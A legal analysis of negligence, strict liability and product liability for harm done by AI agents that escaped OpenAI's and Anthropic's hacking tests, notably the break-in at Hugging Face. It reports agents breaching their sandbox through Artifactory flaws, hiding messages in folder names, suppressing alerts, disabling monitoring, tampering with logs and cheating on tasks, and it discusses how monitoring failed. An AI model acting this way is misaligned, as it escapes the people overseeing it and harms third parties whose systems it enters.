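No developer has reliable figures to put into the formula, and juries don't calculate it. California judges tell jurors to ask how a reasonably careful person would have behaved. The formula is still a good guide to what the lawyers will argue about. L is the loss that a careful person would have expected beforehand, which could be higher than Hugging Face's modest losses because agents that could break into Hugging Face might have broken into a hospital.

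Australian law reaches a similar result by statute. The New South Wales Civil Liability Act 2002 requires courts to weigh the probability and seriousness of the harm, the burden of precautions, and the social utility of the activity that creates the risk. A developer would rely on social utility, because a cyber test is supposed to make a model safer to release.

### OpenAI's side

OpenAI switched off its classifiers to measure its models' full hacking ability, so in Hand's formula the burden of leaving them on includes defeating most of the test's purpose. Weil thinks Hugging Face's strongest argument would be that OpenAI relaxed its safeguards, but he doubts that doing so was unreasonable given what OpenAI knew and stood to learn.

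OpenAI also had containment measures. The agents had no direct internet access and got their software packages through Artifactory. They had to exploit a previously unknown flaw in Artifactory to get out in July. After discovering a compromise on 5 July, OpenAI removed a shared credential from new workloads, blocked the vulnerable routes and reported the flaw to JFrog. The agents that escaped three days later used a different flaw. A jury might well think that a company behaves reasonably if it blocks a flaw it knows about.

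Weil described the precautions as "not obviously careless". He wrote that in July, though, a month before OpenAI published the history of warnings.

### The plaintiff's side

The warnings began before the flagged run in June. OpenAI reports that by 26 May agents had used a flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet, and that around that time an internal team noticed disallowed internet access and agents leaving each other messages. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) puts this a month before on-call staff let the June run continue. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not grasp the significance of the messages. This is a weak defence to a negligence claim, because a company has to act on what it reasonably should have known, and courts generally treat what employees learn in their jobs as known to the employer.

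These warnings also weaken the defence that the July flaw was new. Agents had already got out through Artifactory in May and taken administrator control of it in June through a flaw that OpenAI calls novel. OpenAI then restarted its cyber tests with Artifactory still separating the agents from the internet. After those two incidents, it should not have been too confident that Artifactory would contain them.

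OpenAI already had software that monitored its models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but used it mainly on internal coding work and much less on research runs. OpenAI says the system it has now would have paged its security team more than a day before the breach. A court should discount this claim somewhat, because a system improved after an accident may be unusually good at catching that accident. But if OpenAI could have extended its existing monitoring at moderate cost, the Hand formula favours the plaintiff. OpenAI's first announcement, as quoted by the broadcaster KQED, listed "monitoring during internal testing" among the things the company needed to strengthen.

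A plaintiff could point to two other cheap precautions:

- **Better instructions.** In preliminary experiments after the attack, OpenAI ran ExploitGym with the instructions and surrounding software from Codex, its coding product. The models' tendency to compromise systems outside the test fell to less than 1% of its previous level. If they still hacked the practice targets equally well, OpenAI could have measured their full ability without leaving them so unrestrained.
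- **Fewer hopeless tasks.** No model has ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in OpenAI's version of the test. Those tasks made up 22% of the total but 93% of the ones that agents discussed on their message board. OpenAI could have dropped them, although a test of maximum ability needs hard tasks and an unsolved task may not be impossible.

The California Attorney General alleges more broadly that OpenAI assured the public of strict control and constant oversight but broke its own internal policies. He also alleges that it kept testing despite evidence that its safeguards could not contain the models. According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), the complaint describes models that "cheat on tasks" and try to deceive the systems monitoring them.

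California's complaint alleges that OpenAI admitted to more than 80 losses of control but had made only 27 public when the suit began, IBTimes UK reports. The dates matter more than the total, because restarting the tests would look reckless if OpenAI had known of dozens by early July, while incidents from September would have little bearing on what it should have done in July. California also alleges that OpenAI's models took non-public data from Australian government websites in June, according to IBTimes UK. That would badly damage OpenAI's defense if anyone there knew about it before the Hugging Face attack.

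On the public evidence, the plaintiff should focus more on the restart than on the disabled filters. OpenAI has a good reason for switching off refusals in a hacking test, but a much weaker one for resuming work without monitoring that could catch the next attempt, within two days of finding that its agents had taken over part of the barrier.

### What could fix the standard of care

Courts often begin with industry custom. According to CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (2026), METR and others testified to Congress that many frontier developers rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor models under test, or on prompts to restrain them. If everyone does this, a developer can argue that it was no more careless than its competitors.

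A company can be negligent even if it takes the same precautions as the rest of its industry. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs lost their barges in a storm that they could have avoided if they had carried working radios to hear the weather forecast. Few tug companies supplied radios, but Judge Learned Hand still found the tugs unfit for the voyage, reasoning that a whole industry can be slow to adopt a sensible precaution. The same reasoning could well apply to frontier AI testing, because only a few companies do it and they are racing each other. Security specialists have not settled on a better practice either. *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026), published by IANS, reports that IANS's experts consider the question of industry standards unanswered.

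**A company's own safety framework** can be more specific. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out how the company handles dangerous capabilities. According to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), an AI-assisted report, the state alleges that OpenAI never implemented the continuous monitoring this framework calls for. American courts usually admit such policies as evidence of what was reasonable and feasible, without treating every breach as negligence. Stricter treatment would give companies a reason to write vaguer policies.

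Future plaintiffs could cite the response times that OpenAI has since set for itself. In August it announced a goal of notifying staff within 30 minutes of a monitor flagging concerning activity. If the teams it pages cannot rule out a real problem within another 30 minutes, it expects them to pause the activity. In the training run of 20 September, OpenAI allegedly detected the escape within minutes. If the run continued for two hours after that, OpenAI seems to have missed its target by about an hour, less than a month after publishing it.

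**Government guidance on AI** is too general to help much so far. The AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards agency, is voluntary and advises organisations to test and monitor AI systems, but it doesn't explain how to isolate a hacking test. NIST's older guide to security testing is more useful because it recommends written rules that state which systems human testers may attack. A court could reasonably expect a developer to enforce equivalent limits on an AI system.

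A plaintiff may be able to avoid much of this argument if the defendant broke a statute. Under California's Evidence Code, a court presumes negligence if the defendant broke a law, the violation caused the injury, and the law was meant to protect people like the plaintiff from that kind of harm. The state's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. But the Act is aimed at catastrophic risks, meaning events that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. A company suing over the cost of a forensic investigation would struggle to show that the Act was meant to protect it from that kind of loss.

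### Whether the carelessness caused the break-in

Factual cause usually depends on whether the loss would have happened anyway. California juries decide whether the carelessness was a substantial factor in the harm, and it normally isn't if the same harm would have occurred without it. A plaintiff therefore has to connect OpenAI's omission of a particular precaution to the break-in at Hugging Face.

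OpenAI's claim about its current monitoring is helpful here because a page to staff on 10 July would have left time to stop the tests. OpenAI could object that staff might not have acted on the page, since they let the June run continue after an alert. But that amounts to arguing that its first mistake was harmless because it would have made a second. A better objection is that the agents might have disabled the monitor. According to the Associated Press, California's complaint says OpenAI reported in early October that agents it was using internally had suppressed alerts and turned off monitoring.

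A California rule of evidence also bars a plaintiff from using a defendant's later safety improvements to prove negligence, because companies might otherwise hesitate to make them. She can still use them for other purposes, such as rebutting a claim that the precaution was impossible. She would also argue that the rule covers OpenAI's repairs but not its analysis of the incident, a distinction that many courts accept.

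### What OpenAI could have foreseen

A defendant must have been able to foresee the general kind of harm, but not its details. OpenAI therefore could not defend itself by showing that nobody imagined agents hiding messages in folder names. The harder question is how broadly to describe the harm. OpenAI has studied models that cheat on tests for about a decade, and the Attorney General says the company has warned of AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly as long. But AFP reported that OpenAI had not anticipated an escape like this one, and a developer can know that a model may cheat on a test without knowing that it may break into someone else's systems to do so.

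In May, before the July attack, agents in training runs used Hugging Face login tokens that people had accidentally exposed online, and some used them to create a repository on the site. If OpenAI's staff knew this at the time, an intrusion at Hugging Face was quite foreseeable. If they found out only while investigating the July attack, the plaintiff has to argue that they should have looked sooner.

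Calo told AFP that OpenAI could rely on the lack of precedent but that later defendants could not, because proving foreseeability "shouldn't be so hard now that it's begun to happen". OpenAI's own description of the attack supports his point. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that the company called it a "warning shot" and evidence that, without proper safeguards, capable agents can get around technical controls.

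In the Hand formula, this news raises P. A developer that reasonably put the chance of escape at 1% in June may have to use 10% in September, which moves it from the second row of the table above to the first. Leaving out the same $1 million of monitoring would then be negligent. The higher estimate does not apply to earlier conduct, so a court would have to judge Anthropic's incidents between January and July by what Anthropic knew before OpenAI's announcement of 21 July.

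### Actual damage

A negligence claim requires a real loss, so a near miss gives nobody a claim, however careless the test was. Hugging Face had a real loss because it paid for forensic specialists and rebuilt machines. The company that Anthropic's internal research model broke into is less certain to have a claim. If the model changed nothing before it stopped, the company's only loss may be the cost of checking its systems.

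### When the developer has the evidence

Hugging Face recorded what the agents did on its own machines, but OpenAI holds the records of what its staff saw, discussed and decided. This is one reason Weil calls proving fault the central difficulty. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI asked independent investigators from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, a period that excludes the warnings of May, June and early July.

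State officials can demand documents before they sue. California served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of September (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). The Attorney General alleges that OpenAI answered with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external messages. Alabama has also issued a subpoena, Axios reports, and other states have asked OpenAI to preserve its records.

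A private plaintiff has to sue before she can use **discovery**, the stage of an American lawsuit in which each side can demand documents and question witnesses under oath. She would want the messages around the June decision to let the run continue, the discussion before the July restart, and any estimate of what better monitoring would have cost. A court can penalise a party that destroys such records. OpenAI says its models sometimes tried to tamper with their own logs, but that none of the attempts it observed affected the copies its monitors and graders used.

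Discovery has limits. OpenAI's outside lawyers brought in CrowdStrike, so the company may claim that the firm's findings are privileged. That argument doesn't always work. In 2020 a federal court made Capital One hand over a forensic report on a data breach that lawyers had commissioned, because the bank would have needed one anyway. Cost is probably the bigger obstacle for a small victim. A plaintiff who had lost $50,000 could not sensibly pay for an investigation on the scale of METR's.

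***Res ipsa loquitur***, Latin for "the thing speaks for itself", helps a plaintiff who lacks inside evidence. In the English case *Byrne v Boadle* (1863), a barrel of flour fell from a warehouse window onto a man in the street. He could not say who had dropped it or why, but barrels do not normally fall out of windows unless someone is careless, so the warehouse owner had to show that he had not been negligent. In California, the plaintiff must show that the accident is of a kind that normally happens only through negligence, that the defendant controlled whatever caused it, and that her own conduct did not cause it. The court then presumes negligence unless the defendant produces evidence of care.

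OpenAI controlled the test, but it is not clear that agents escape only when developers are careless. Weil argues for strict liability on the ground that serious risk remains even after reasonable precautions. If he is right, an escape is weak evidence of carelessness, and a plaintiff who relies on his argument weakens her case for *res ipsa*. OpenAI could also offer its sandbox and its repairs of 5 and 6 July as evidence of care, which would end the presumption of negligence and leave the jury to decide whether OpenAI was negligent.

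The doctrine fits the Anthropic incidents better. A test that is supposed to be offline does not usually end up connected to the internet unless somebody was careless. Control is harder to prove, because Anthropic and Irregular were both involved and a victim might not know which of them was at fault. In *Ybarra v. Spangard* (1944), a patient woke from an appendix operation with an injured shoulder and could not say which of the doctors and nurses was to blame. California's supreme court let him use *res ipsa* against all of them and left them to explain what had happened while he was unconscious.

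## Liability without fault for dangerous tests

Under negligence law, third parties bear any damage that a test causes despite the developer's reasonable care. In the monitoring example, that damage was an expected $0.4 million per test. Strict liability would make the developer pay for this damage too, and Weil wants American courts to apply strict liability to frontier AI development.

### From a flooded mine to the Restatements

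The doctrine of abnormally dangerous activities goes back to *Rylands v Fletcher*, which the House of Lords decided in 1868. Rylands, a mill owner, hired contractors to build a reservoir. They found old mine shafts under the site and did not seal them properly. When the reservoir filled, water burst through the shafts and flooded Fletcher's coal mine. Rylands himself had not been careless, but he had to pay for the damage. Earlier in the case, Judge Blackburn had reasoned that anyone who brings onto his land something likely to do mischief if it escapes "must keep it in at his peril". Lord Cairns limited this rule to "non-natural" uses of land.

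Blackburn's principle would help few victims of escaped AI agents in England today, although it seems to fit such cases. English courts now treat the rule as part of the law protecting land, so a claimant needs an interest in the damaged land. In *Transco v Stockport* (2003), the House of Lords also confined the rule to exceptionally dangerous uses. Australia's High Court went further in 1994 and absorbed the rule into negligence.

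American courts kept the idea and widened it. Most start from the Restatements of Torts, summaries of the law by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and professors. Section 519 of the *Restatement (Second)*, quoted in vLex's *Section 39 Ultra-Hazardous Activity* (2012), makes a person liable for harm from an abnormally dangerous activity even if he "exercised the utmost care". Section 520 lists six factors for deciding which activities qualify. According to the study guide Fiveable, courts weigh the factors together, and no single one is decisive.

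Section 20 of the newer *Restatement (Third)*, reproduced in Lewis & Clark Law School's *Strict Liability*, has a shorter test. The activity must create a "foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm" even when everyone takes reasonable care, and it must not be "one of common usage". The law school's course notes give the example of a farmer who burns off straw. Even with every reasonable precaution, such fires escape about 10% of the time and are likely to do substantial damage to the neighbours' land. The monitored hacking test escapes only 2% of the time, but a small chance of a very large loss can still be a significant risk.

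### A hacking test and a multiple-choice test

A court could not sensibly decide whether AI testing as a whole is abnormally dangerous, because tests differ too much. Suppose a developer runs two tests on the same model. In one, a hacking test, the developer switches off the model's refusals, gives thousands of agents hacking tools, and relies on software to keep them off the internet. In the other, the model answers 1,000 multiple-choice chemistry questions without tools or network access, and a simple program marks the answers.

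| Factor in section 520 | Hacking test with safeguards off | Multiple-choice test |
|---|---|---|
| High risk of some harm to others | Yes, judging by the incidents of 2026 | No |
| Harm likely to be great | Uncertain: Hugging Face's losses seem modest, but a hospital's might not be | No |
| Reasonable care cannot remove the risk | Disputed | No: the model can only choose letters |
| Uncommon activity | Yes, at this scale | No: students can run such tests |
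| Unsuitable place | Yes, if the machines have a route to the internet | No |
| Danger outweighs value to the community | Probably not, because the results help to show whether a model is safe to release | No |

The multiple-choice test meets none of the factors for strict liability. The hacking test has a reasonable claim to qualify, but a high risk and the likelihood of great harm would not be enough. In *New Meadows Holding Co. v. Washington Water Power Co*, a 1984 case about a natural gas explosion, Pearson wrote that a court cannot impose strict liability on those two factors alone. He would have refused to impose it even if reasonable care could not have removed the risk.

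Section 20 is more favourable to the victim here than section 520, because it does not list the activity's value to the community as a separate factor. That value is probably a developer's best argument under section 520.

A developer could also avoid strict liability by changing the test. If it ran the same agents on machines with no connection to outside networks, reasonable care would remove most of the risk to third parties. Strict liability would give developers a reason to isolate their tests this way whenever isolation cost less than the damage it prevented.

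Even when an activity qualifies, strict liability covers only the kind of harm that makes it dangerous. In *Foster v. Preston Mill* (1954), blasting frightened the mother mink on a nearby farm, and they killed their kittens. The blasting company was not strictly liable, because the risk of frightening mink is not what makes blasting abnormally dangerous. Likewise, strict liability for a hacking test would cover a break-in, but probably not a fire caused by overloaded computers.

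Section 20's limit to "physical harm" is a bigger problem for Hugging Face. The term covers injury to people and damage to land or tangible objects. Hugging Face's known losses are clean-up costs and copied data, and nobody has reported broken hardware. A judge could therefore accept that the test was abnormally dangerous and still award Hugging Face nothing under section 20. A patient injured because agents shut down a hospital's equipment would not have this difficulty.

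### Weil's argument

Weil developed his argument in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, an article he first circulated in 2024, and applied it to the Hugging Face attack in 2026. The argument has three premises.

The first premise is that serious risk remains after reasonable care. Weil points out that developers cannot verify that a model is aligned, meaning that it reliably does what they intend. His example is the July attack, which neither OpenAI's training nor its containment prevented.

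The attack is weaker evidence for this premise than it seemed in July. The warnings OpenAI disclosed in August suggest that better monitoring might have stopped the agents, in which case the cause was carelessness. The Anthropic incidents are even weaker evidence, because they began with a misconfigured network. However, OpenAI blocked the Artifactory flaws it knew about in early July, and its agents found another within days. No developer can block a flaw that nobody has discovered, so some risk probably remains however carefully a developer runs a test like this.

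The second premise is that the activity is uncommon. Only a few companies build frontier models, and fewer still have thousands of them hack with their safeguards off. In *Luthringer v. Moore* (1948), an exterminator's cyanide gas seeped into a pharmacy and poisoned a man who worked there. The exterminator argued that fumigators commonly used the gas, but the California Supreme Court replied that fumigators were few and their work was specialised, and it held him strictly liable. A developer that defended its hacking tests as normal practice among AI labs could expect a court to give the same answer.

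The third premise, that the developer is best placed to reduce the risk, is a reason for the policy rather than one of the factors in section 520. Weil's 2024 essay *Your AI Breaks It?* argues that developers understand their systems far better than regulators do, and will use that knowledge if they have to pay for any harm, whether or not they followed best practice. Trout's *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) reports that economic studies tend to agree, finding that developers can usually prevent harm at the lowest cost and that a model's operator has less influence as the model becomes more autonomous.

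Trout also cites the legal theorist George Fletcher's fairness argument that people should be strictly liable when they expose others to far more risk than those others create for them. That describes a hacking test well, since Hugging Face had no agents that might have broken into OpenAI.

Weil concludes from these premises that judges should treat frontier AI development as abnormally dangerous. *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, his summary from February 2024, adds that state legislatures could instead tell courts to apply strict liability to certain AI harms. The Rhode Island and New York bills would do something similar.

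"Frontier AI development" is a very broad category for a judge to accept as abnormally dangerous, because it includes low-risk work such as giving a model a multiple-choice test. A plaintiff would do better to argue that it is abnormally dangerous to run hacking agents with reduced safeguards on machines that could reach the internet. That argument would cover the July attack, and a judge could accept it without ruling on the rest of the industry.

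### How many tests to run

The developer in the monitoring example would take the same care in each test under strict liability as under negligence, because monitoring would still save it more in damages than it cost. The only change would be that the developer, rather than the victims, would pay for the damage that monitoring doesn't prevent. Over 100 monitored tests, agents would escape about twice and do $20 million of damage each time.

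The economist Steven Shavell showed in 1980 that strict liability influences how much of an activity people do, which economists call the activity level, as well as how carefully they do it. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, gives the example of driving, where the activity level is how many miles someone drives and the care level is how cautiously he drives each mile.

Negligence law mostly ignores whether, or how much, someone should engage in an activity. In Weil's example, a driver runs someone over with an SUV. A court would ask whether he was speeding, texting or drunk, but not whether the trip was worth the risk to other people.

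The same gap exists for AI tests. Suppose a developer is considering four hacking tests, each less useful than the one before, and monitoring is their only cost apart from the damage they may do:

| Test | Value to the developer | Runs it under negligence (cost: $1 million)? | Runs it under strict liability (expected cost: $1.4 million)? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $5 million | Yes | Yes |
| B | $2 million | Yes | Yes |
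| C | $1.2 million | Yes | No |
| D | $0.8 million | No | No |

Test C is worth $1.2 million to the developer but costs $1.4 million once the expected damage to strangers is included. If nobody else benefits from it, the developer should not run it. Under a negligence rule, the developer runs it anyway, because strangers bear $0.4 million of the cost.

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in its July test, and each one increased the chance that an agent would find a way out. A jury could judge whether OpenAI should have restarted its tests on 7 July, but it would struggle to judge whether the company would have learned nearly as much from half as many agents. OpenAI is much better placed to work that out, but negligence law gives it little reason to do so.

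### Why a court might refuse

American courts seldom add new activities to the category of abnormally dangerous activities. The jury-instruction notes of the Illinois Courts mention a refusal to include the manufacture of PCBs, a group of toxic industrial chemicals, and a failed claim about a warehouse full of flammable liquids. An opinion from the Maryland Courts describes a trial judge's refusal to include pile driving at Baltimore's Inner Harbor. Some decisions do extend strict liability. In *Dyer v. Maine Drilling & Blasting*, which Open Casebook reproduces, Maine's highest court adopted it for abnormally dangerous activities, but the case was about blasting, which most other states already included.

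Weil accepts that extending the doctrine to software development would be a significant change, but he thinks it fits the reasons for the doctrine. He may be right, but given the existing cases, the first plaintiff to argue this would probably lose.

The most troublesome precedent is *Indiana Harbor Belt Railroad v. American Cyanamid* (1990). American Cyanamid, a chemical company, shipped a tank car of acrylonitrile, a toxic and flammable liquid, which leaked in a rail yard near Chicago. The clean-up cost nearly $1 million. The trial judge applied strict liability, but Judge Richard Posner reversed on appeal. He reasoned that the chemical leaked because somebody was careless with the tank car, so the threat of negligence claims should be enough to prevent such leaks. Sykes (2007), in *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, attributes the disagreement in the case to different views of how to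 read the Restatement factors and apply them to the facts.

Posner's reasoning closely fits the Anthropic incidents, because the models would have stayed offline if Anthropic or Irregular had checked the network settings. A developer could similarly argue that if better monitoring would have stopped the July attack, victims can sue for negligence and don't need strict liability.

Weil's best reply is that OpenAI's agents looked for a way out, which acrylonitrile in a tank car does not do. Ordinary care is therefore less dependable against such agents than against a leaking chemical. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) makes a related contrast with dynamite, which is very dangerous but does harm within predictable limits. An AI system may act in ways nobody intended, even after its developer has taken every available measure to prevent this.

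Unpredictability could also weaken the plaintiff's case, because section 20 requires a foreseeable risk. But the general risk that a hacking agent will hack someone is now easy to foresee, even if nobody can predict how it will escape or whom it will attack.

A developer might also argue that the agents' own decisions caused the damage. Courts have been unsympathetic to similar arguments about human criminals. In *Yukon Equipment v. Fireman's Fund* (1978), an Alaska case, thieves blew up an explosives storage site near Anchorage, apparently to hide an earlier theft. The court still held the company that had stored the explosives strictly liable for the damage to other people's property. If the thieves' actions did not excuse that company, it is hard to see why the actions of a developer's own agents should excuse the developer.

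### Fewer tests and fewer disclosures

Ketan Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, makes the fullest case against strict liability in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He defends negligence as the main basis of liability for AI developers and warns that the threat of being sued discourages them from investigating and disclosing new risks. Society depends on developers to do both, because they know the most about their models.

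Strict liability might lead a developer not to look for damage its tests have caused. When Anthropic searched its own records in July, the organisations it reached had noticed nothing. Under strict liability, telling them would have given each victim most of what it needed for a claim, because the victim would only have had to prove that Anthropic's model caused the damage. Under negligence, the victim would also have had to prove carelessness.

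Strict liability would weaken a different reason for secrecy. In a negligence case, the most damaging documents often show what staff knew and which precautions they rejected. Those documents matter much less under strict liability, so staff would have less reason to avoid writing things down. Developers would probably become more open about why an incident happened but less open about whether one had happened. That seems worse for third parties, because a victim who never learns of the break-in cannot claim under any rule.

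The obvious remedy is to make disclosure compulsory. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, but a loss of control over a model generally counts only if it causes death or injury, so a break-in that only exposed data might not qualify. Ramakrishnan wants regulators or neutral outside experts to have the power to check that developers investigate and reduce risks properly. Weil's *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024) gives liability a larger role, rejecting an earlier proposal by Ramakrishnan and two co-authors to use tort law mostly to fill gaps until proper regulation arrives.

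Developers might also respond to strict liability by running fewer safety tests. This danger would be serious if the rule applied only to tests, because a developer could then reduce its liability by skipping the hacking test and releasing the model without knowing what it could do. Weil's proposal also covers deployment, so a developer that skipped a test might still have to pay for damage the model caused after release.

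But a developer wouldn't pay for all the later damage. Much of the harm from a released model comes from people who misuse it, and Ramakrishnan doubts that courts would hold developers strictly liable for every misuse. He imagines a model that teaches coding so well that a beginner learns enough to rob a cryptocurrency wallet. If courts didn't make the developer pay in such cases, it could still save money by skipping tests.

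### Who should pay for useful tests

Ramakrishnan's other main objection is that strict liability makes developers pay all the costs of an activity when they receive only some of its benefits. Suppose Test C is worth $1.2 million to the developer and would also teach other developers and regulators something worth $0.5 million. The total benefit would be $1.7 million and the total cost $1.4 million, so the developer should run the test. But under strict liability the developer would compare its own $1.2 million benefit with the $1.4 million cost and cancel the test.

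In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil replies that strict liability would slow AI development only when the expected harm came close to the benefits. If the benefits are larger, developers and their customers should be willing to pay. That is a fair answer for products people buy, but customers don't pay a single developer to make the whole industry safer. Weil acknowledges that safety research is a public good, which benefits everyone whether or not they pay for it, and suggests prizes and government subsidies.

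In the example, a subsidy of $300,000 would be enough to persuade the developer to run test C, and any victims would still be compensated. This seems fairer than the present arrangement, in which the victims provide the subsidy. If OpenAI was not negligent in July, Hugging Face helped to pay for OpenAI's research without being asked. However, legislators would have to create the subsidy, and they might adopt strict liability without it.

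Ramakrishnan proposes a compromise that judges could adopt themselves. Under his malfunction doctrine, a negligence case could go to the jury without further evidence of carelessness if the model did something closely analogous to a crime or an intentional tort. A break-in at Hugging Face would surely qualify. The doctrine would help victims when the developer holds all the records. But a developer that convinced the jury it had been careful would still owe nothing, and its victims would bear the remaining $0.4 million per test.

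### Whether a model under test is a product

Product liability is a separate form of strict liability. The plaintiff doesn't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless or that its business was abnormally dangerous, but she must prove that a defect in the product injured her. In cases about defective design, courts often weigh the product's risks against its benefits, much as they would in a negligence case.

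In *Greenman v. Yuba Power Products* (1963), California's supreme court held a manufacturer strictly liable for a defective article that it "places on the market". The court extended this protection to bystanders six years later, so being a bystander would not prevent Hugging Face from suing. But OpenAI had not put either the research model or the less restricted version of GPT-5.6 Sol on the market. Ramakrishnan lists internal deployment among the situations that product liability does not properly cover.

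The plaintiff would face other difficulties even if the model had been for sale. American courts have only begun to decide whether AI software is a product. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed a product liability claim over the chatbot app Character.AI to proceed, but that app was available to the public. The plaintiff would also have to identify a defect, and *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* warns that this may be impossible when a model misbehaves despite every available precaution. A developer could also argue that a model with its refusals switched off is working as intended when it hacks something.

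### The EU's two directives

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product. It applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, so it cannot apply to the models that OpenAI and Anthropic were already using in the incidents of summer 2026.

A manufacturer is not liable under the directive if it proves that it neither placed the product on the market nor put it into service. Placing a product on the market means supplying it for the first time for distribution, consumption or use in the EU as part of a commercial activity. A developer that keeps a model to itself has not placed it on the market.

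"Putting into service" is less clear. It means the first use of a product in the EU, in the course of a commercial activity, when nobody has yet placed the product on the market. If a developer tested an unreleased model in a Dublin data centre, a victim could argue that the test was the model's first use and that preparing a product for sale is a commercial activity. The developer would reply that a company tests a product to find out whether it is ready to go into service. The developer's reading seems more natural, but the directive does not clearly rule out the victim's. The victim's argument would fail if the developer ran the test in Virginia, because the first use would then be outside the EU.

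The directive would do little for a company like Hugging Face anyway, because only individuals can claim. A business could not claim for having to rebuild its servers, for example. Individuals can claim for death, injury, damage to private property, and the loss or corruption of data that they do not use professionally, so someone whose family photographs an agent deleted might have a claim.

The European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022. The proposal was based on fault, although *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* describes it as partly a strict liability measure. The directive would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, presume that a defendant's fault had caused what the AI did. That would have helped with the problem of developers holding all the records. The Commission announced in February 2025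 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and formally withdrew it that October.

European victims of a test therefore depend mainly on national law, which usually requires fault. France is a partial exception. Its civil code makes people liable without fault for damage done by things in their keeping, although French lawyers disagree about whether software is a "thing".

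### Trout's narrower rule

Cristian Trout, a researcher on AI insurance, would keep ordinary law for most accidents and apply a special rule to catastrophes. In 2024, he proposed this rule for "Critical AI Occurrences", events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. In a 2025 article, he restated it for a narrow set of catastrophic non-product accidents, where "catastrophic" means rare, sudden and causing more than $100 million of damage. One example is a model that escapes during testing, copies itself to other servers and commits several major cybercrimes before anyone shuts it down. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has an interest in developers buying insurance, though he states that it did not fund the article.

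The rule would make the developer strictly liable, so it could not defend itself by proving that it had been careful. It could still argue that the claimant had wrongfully caused the accident or failed to limit the losses.

Trout would also cap liability well above what the developer could afford and require insurance. Victims should then receive more than they would from a bankrupt company, which could not pay in full even if its liability were uncapped. He thinks insurance would be unaffordable without a cap, and that raising the cap far beyond about $200 billion would make developers do less rather than take more care.

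Finally, liability would be exclusive, meaning victims could claim only from the developer. This would reduce litigation and protect insurers from paying under several companies' policies for the same accident.

Trout borrowed the design from nuclear power. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) describes international nuclear schemes in which all claims go through reactor operators, who pay without proof of fault. It warns that copying these schemes for AI could lead to disputes over what counts as an "AI incident".

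The Hugging Face attack shows how such a dispute might go. Its known losses are far below $100 million, so under the 2025 threshold Hugging Face would still have to prove negligence. Under the 2024 definition, its lawyers could argue that agents able to break into Hugging Face could easily have caused a catastrophe elsewhere. OpenAI would reply that the agents were focused only on their test. A fixed threshold would avoid that argument, but it would oddly require the victims of a $90 million accident to prove fault while exempting the victims of a $110 million accident.

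Weil objects to the cap in *Your AI Breaks It?*, arguing that capping liability makes sense only if the main purpose is to compensate victims rather than prevent catastrophes. Regulators know how to make nuclear plants safe, so they can prevent catastrophes there without relying on liability, but nobody yet knows how to write equivalent rules for frontier AI. Trout replies that bankruptcy already imposes a lower cap.

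Exclusive liability would, oddly, shield test contractors from victims' lawsuits over a catastrophe but not over a smaller accident. If a misconfigured test like Irregular's led to a catastrophe, victims could sue only the developer, and the contractor would owe nothing unless its contract with the developer required it to contribute. If the same mistake exposed a few hundred rows of a stranger's database, the stranger could sue the contractor under ordinary negligence law.

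## Which losses can be recovered, and who can sue for them

A third party whose data an agent exposed could prove that the developer was careless and still receive nothing, because courts compensate some kinds of loss much more readily than others. Negligence law often doesn't cover the money a victim spends after a break-in. The hacking statutes cover those costs better, but they require the victim to prove knowledge or intent.

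Suppose agents under test get into a company that stores files for other businesses. They take control of several servers, alter some of the software and copy login keys. The company then adds up its losses:

- $1.2 million for the investigation, including repairs that the investigators made along the way
- $0.3 million to replace passwords and keys
- $0.5 million in sales lost while the service was down
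- $0.2 million to notify customers
- $5 million for lost reputation, which is the company's own estimate of the business it will lose

The first four items come to $2.2 million, and the whole bill is $7.2 million.

### Losing money without physical damage

Negligence law usually doesn't compensate pure economic loss, meaning money that someone loses without being injured or having property damaged. Courts can apply this rule separately to each loss from the same accident, as in the English case *Spartan Steel v Martin* (1973). Workmen digging up a road cut the power cable to a steel factory. The power cut damaged a batch of metal in the furnace, which reduced the metal's value by £368 and lost the factory £400 in profit. The factory also lost £1,767 of profit on four more batches that it had no power to melt. The Court of Appeal awarded the £368 and the £400 but refused the £1,767, because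 that loss did not come from any damage to the factory's property.

Judges adopted the rule because one accident can cost a huge number of people money. In 2015 a gas well at Aliso Canyon, near Los Angeles, began to leak. Thousands of residents moved out temporarily, and local shops lost customers. California's supreme court held in 2019 that the shops could not sue in negligence for their lost income. The court allows exceptions where the two sides have a special relationship. In *J'Aire v. Gregory* (1979), a restaurant could sue a builder who was late in renovating its premises, although the builder's contract was with the landlord. The builder's work was meant to benefit the restaurant, whereas a developer's hacking test is not meant to benefit a company its agents break into.

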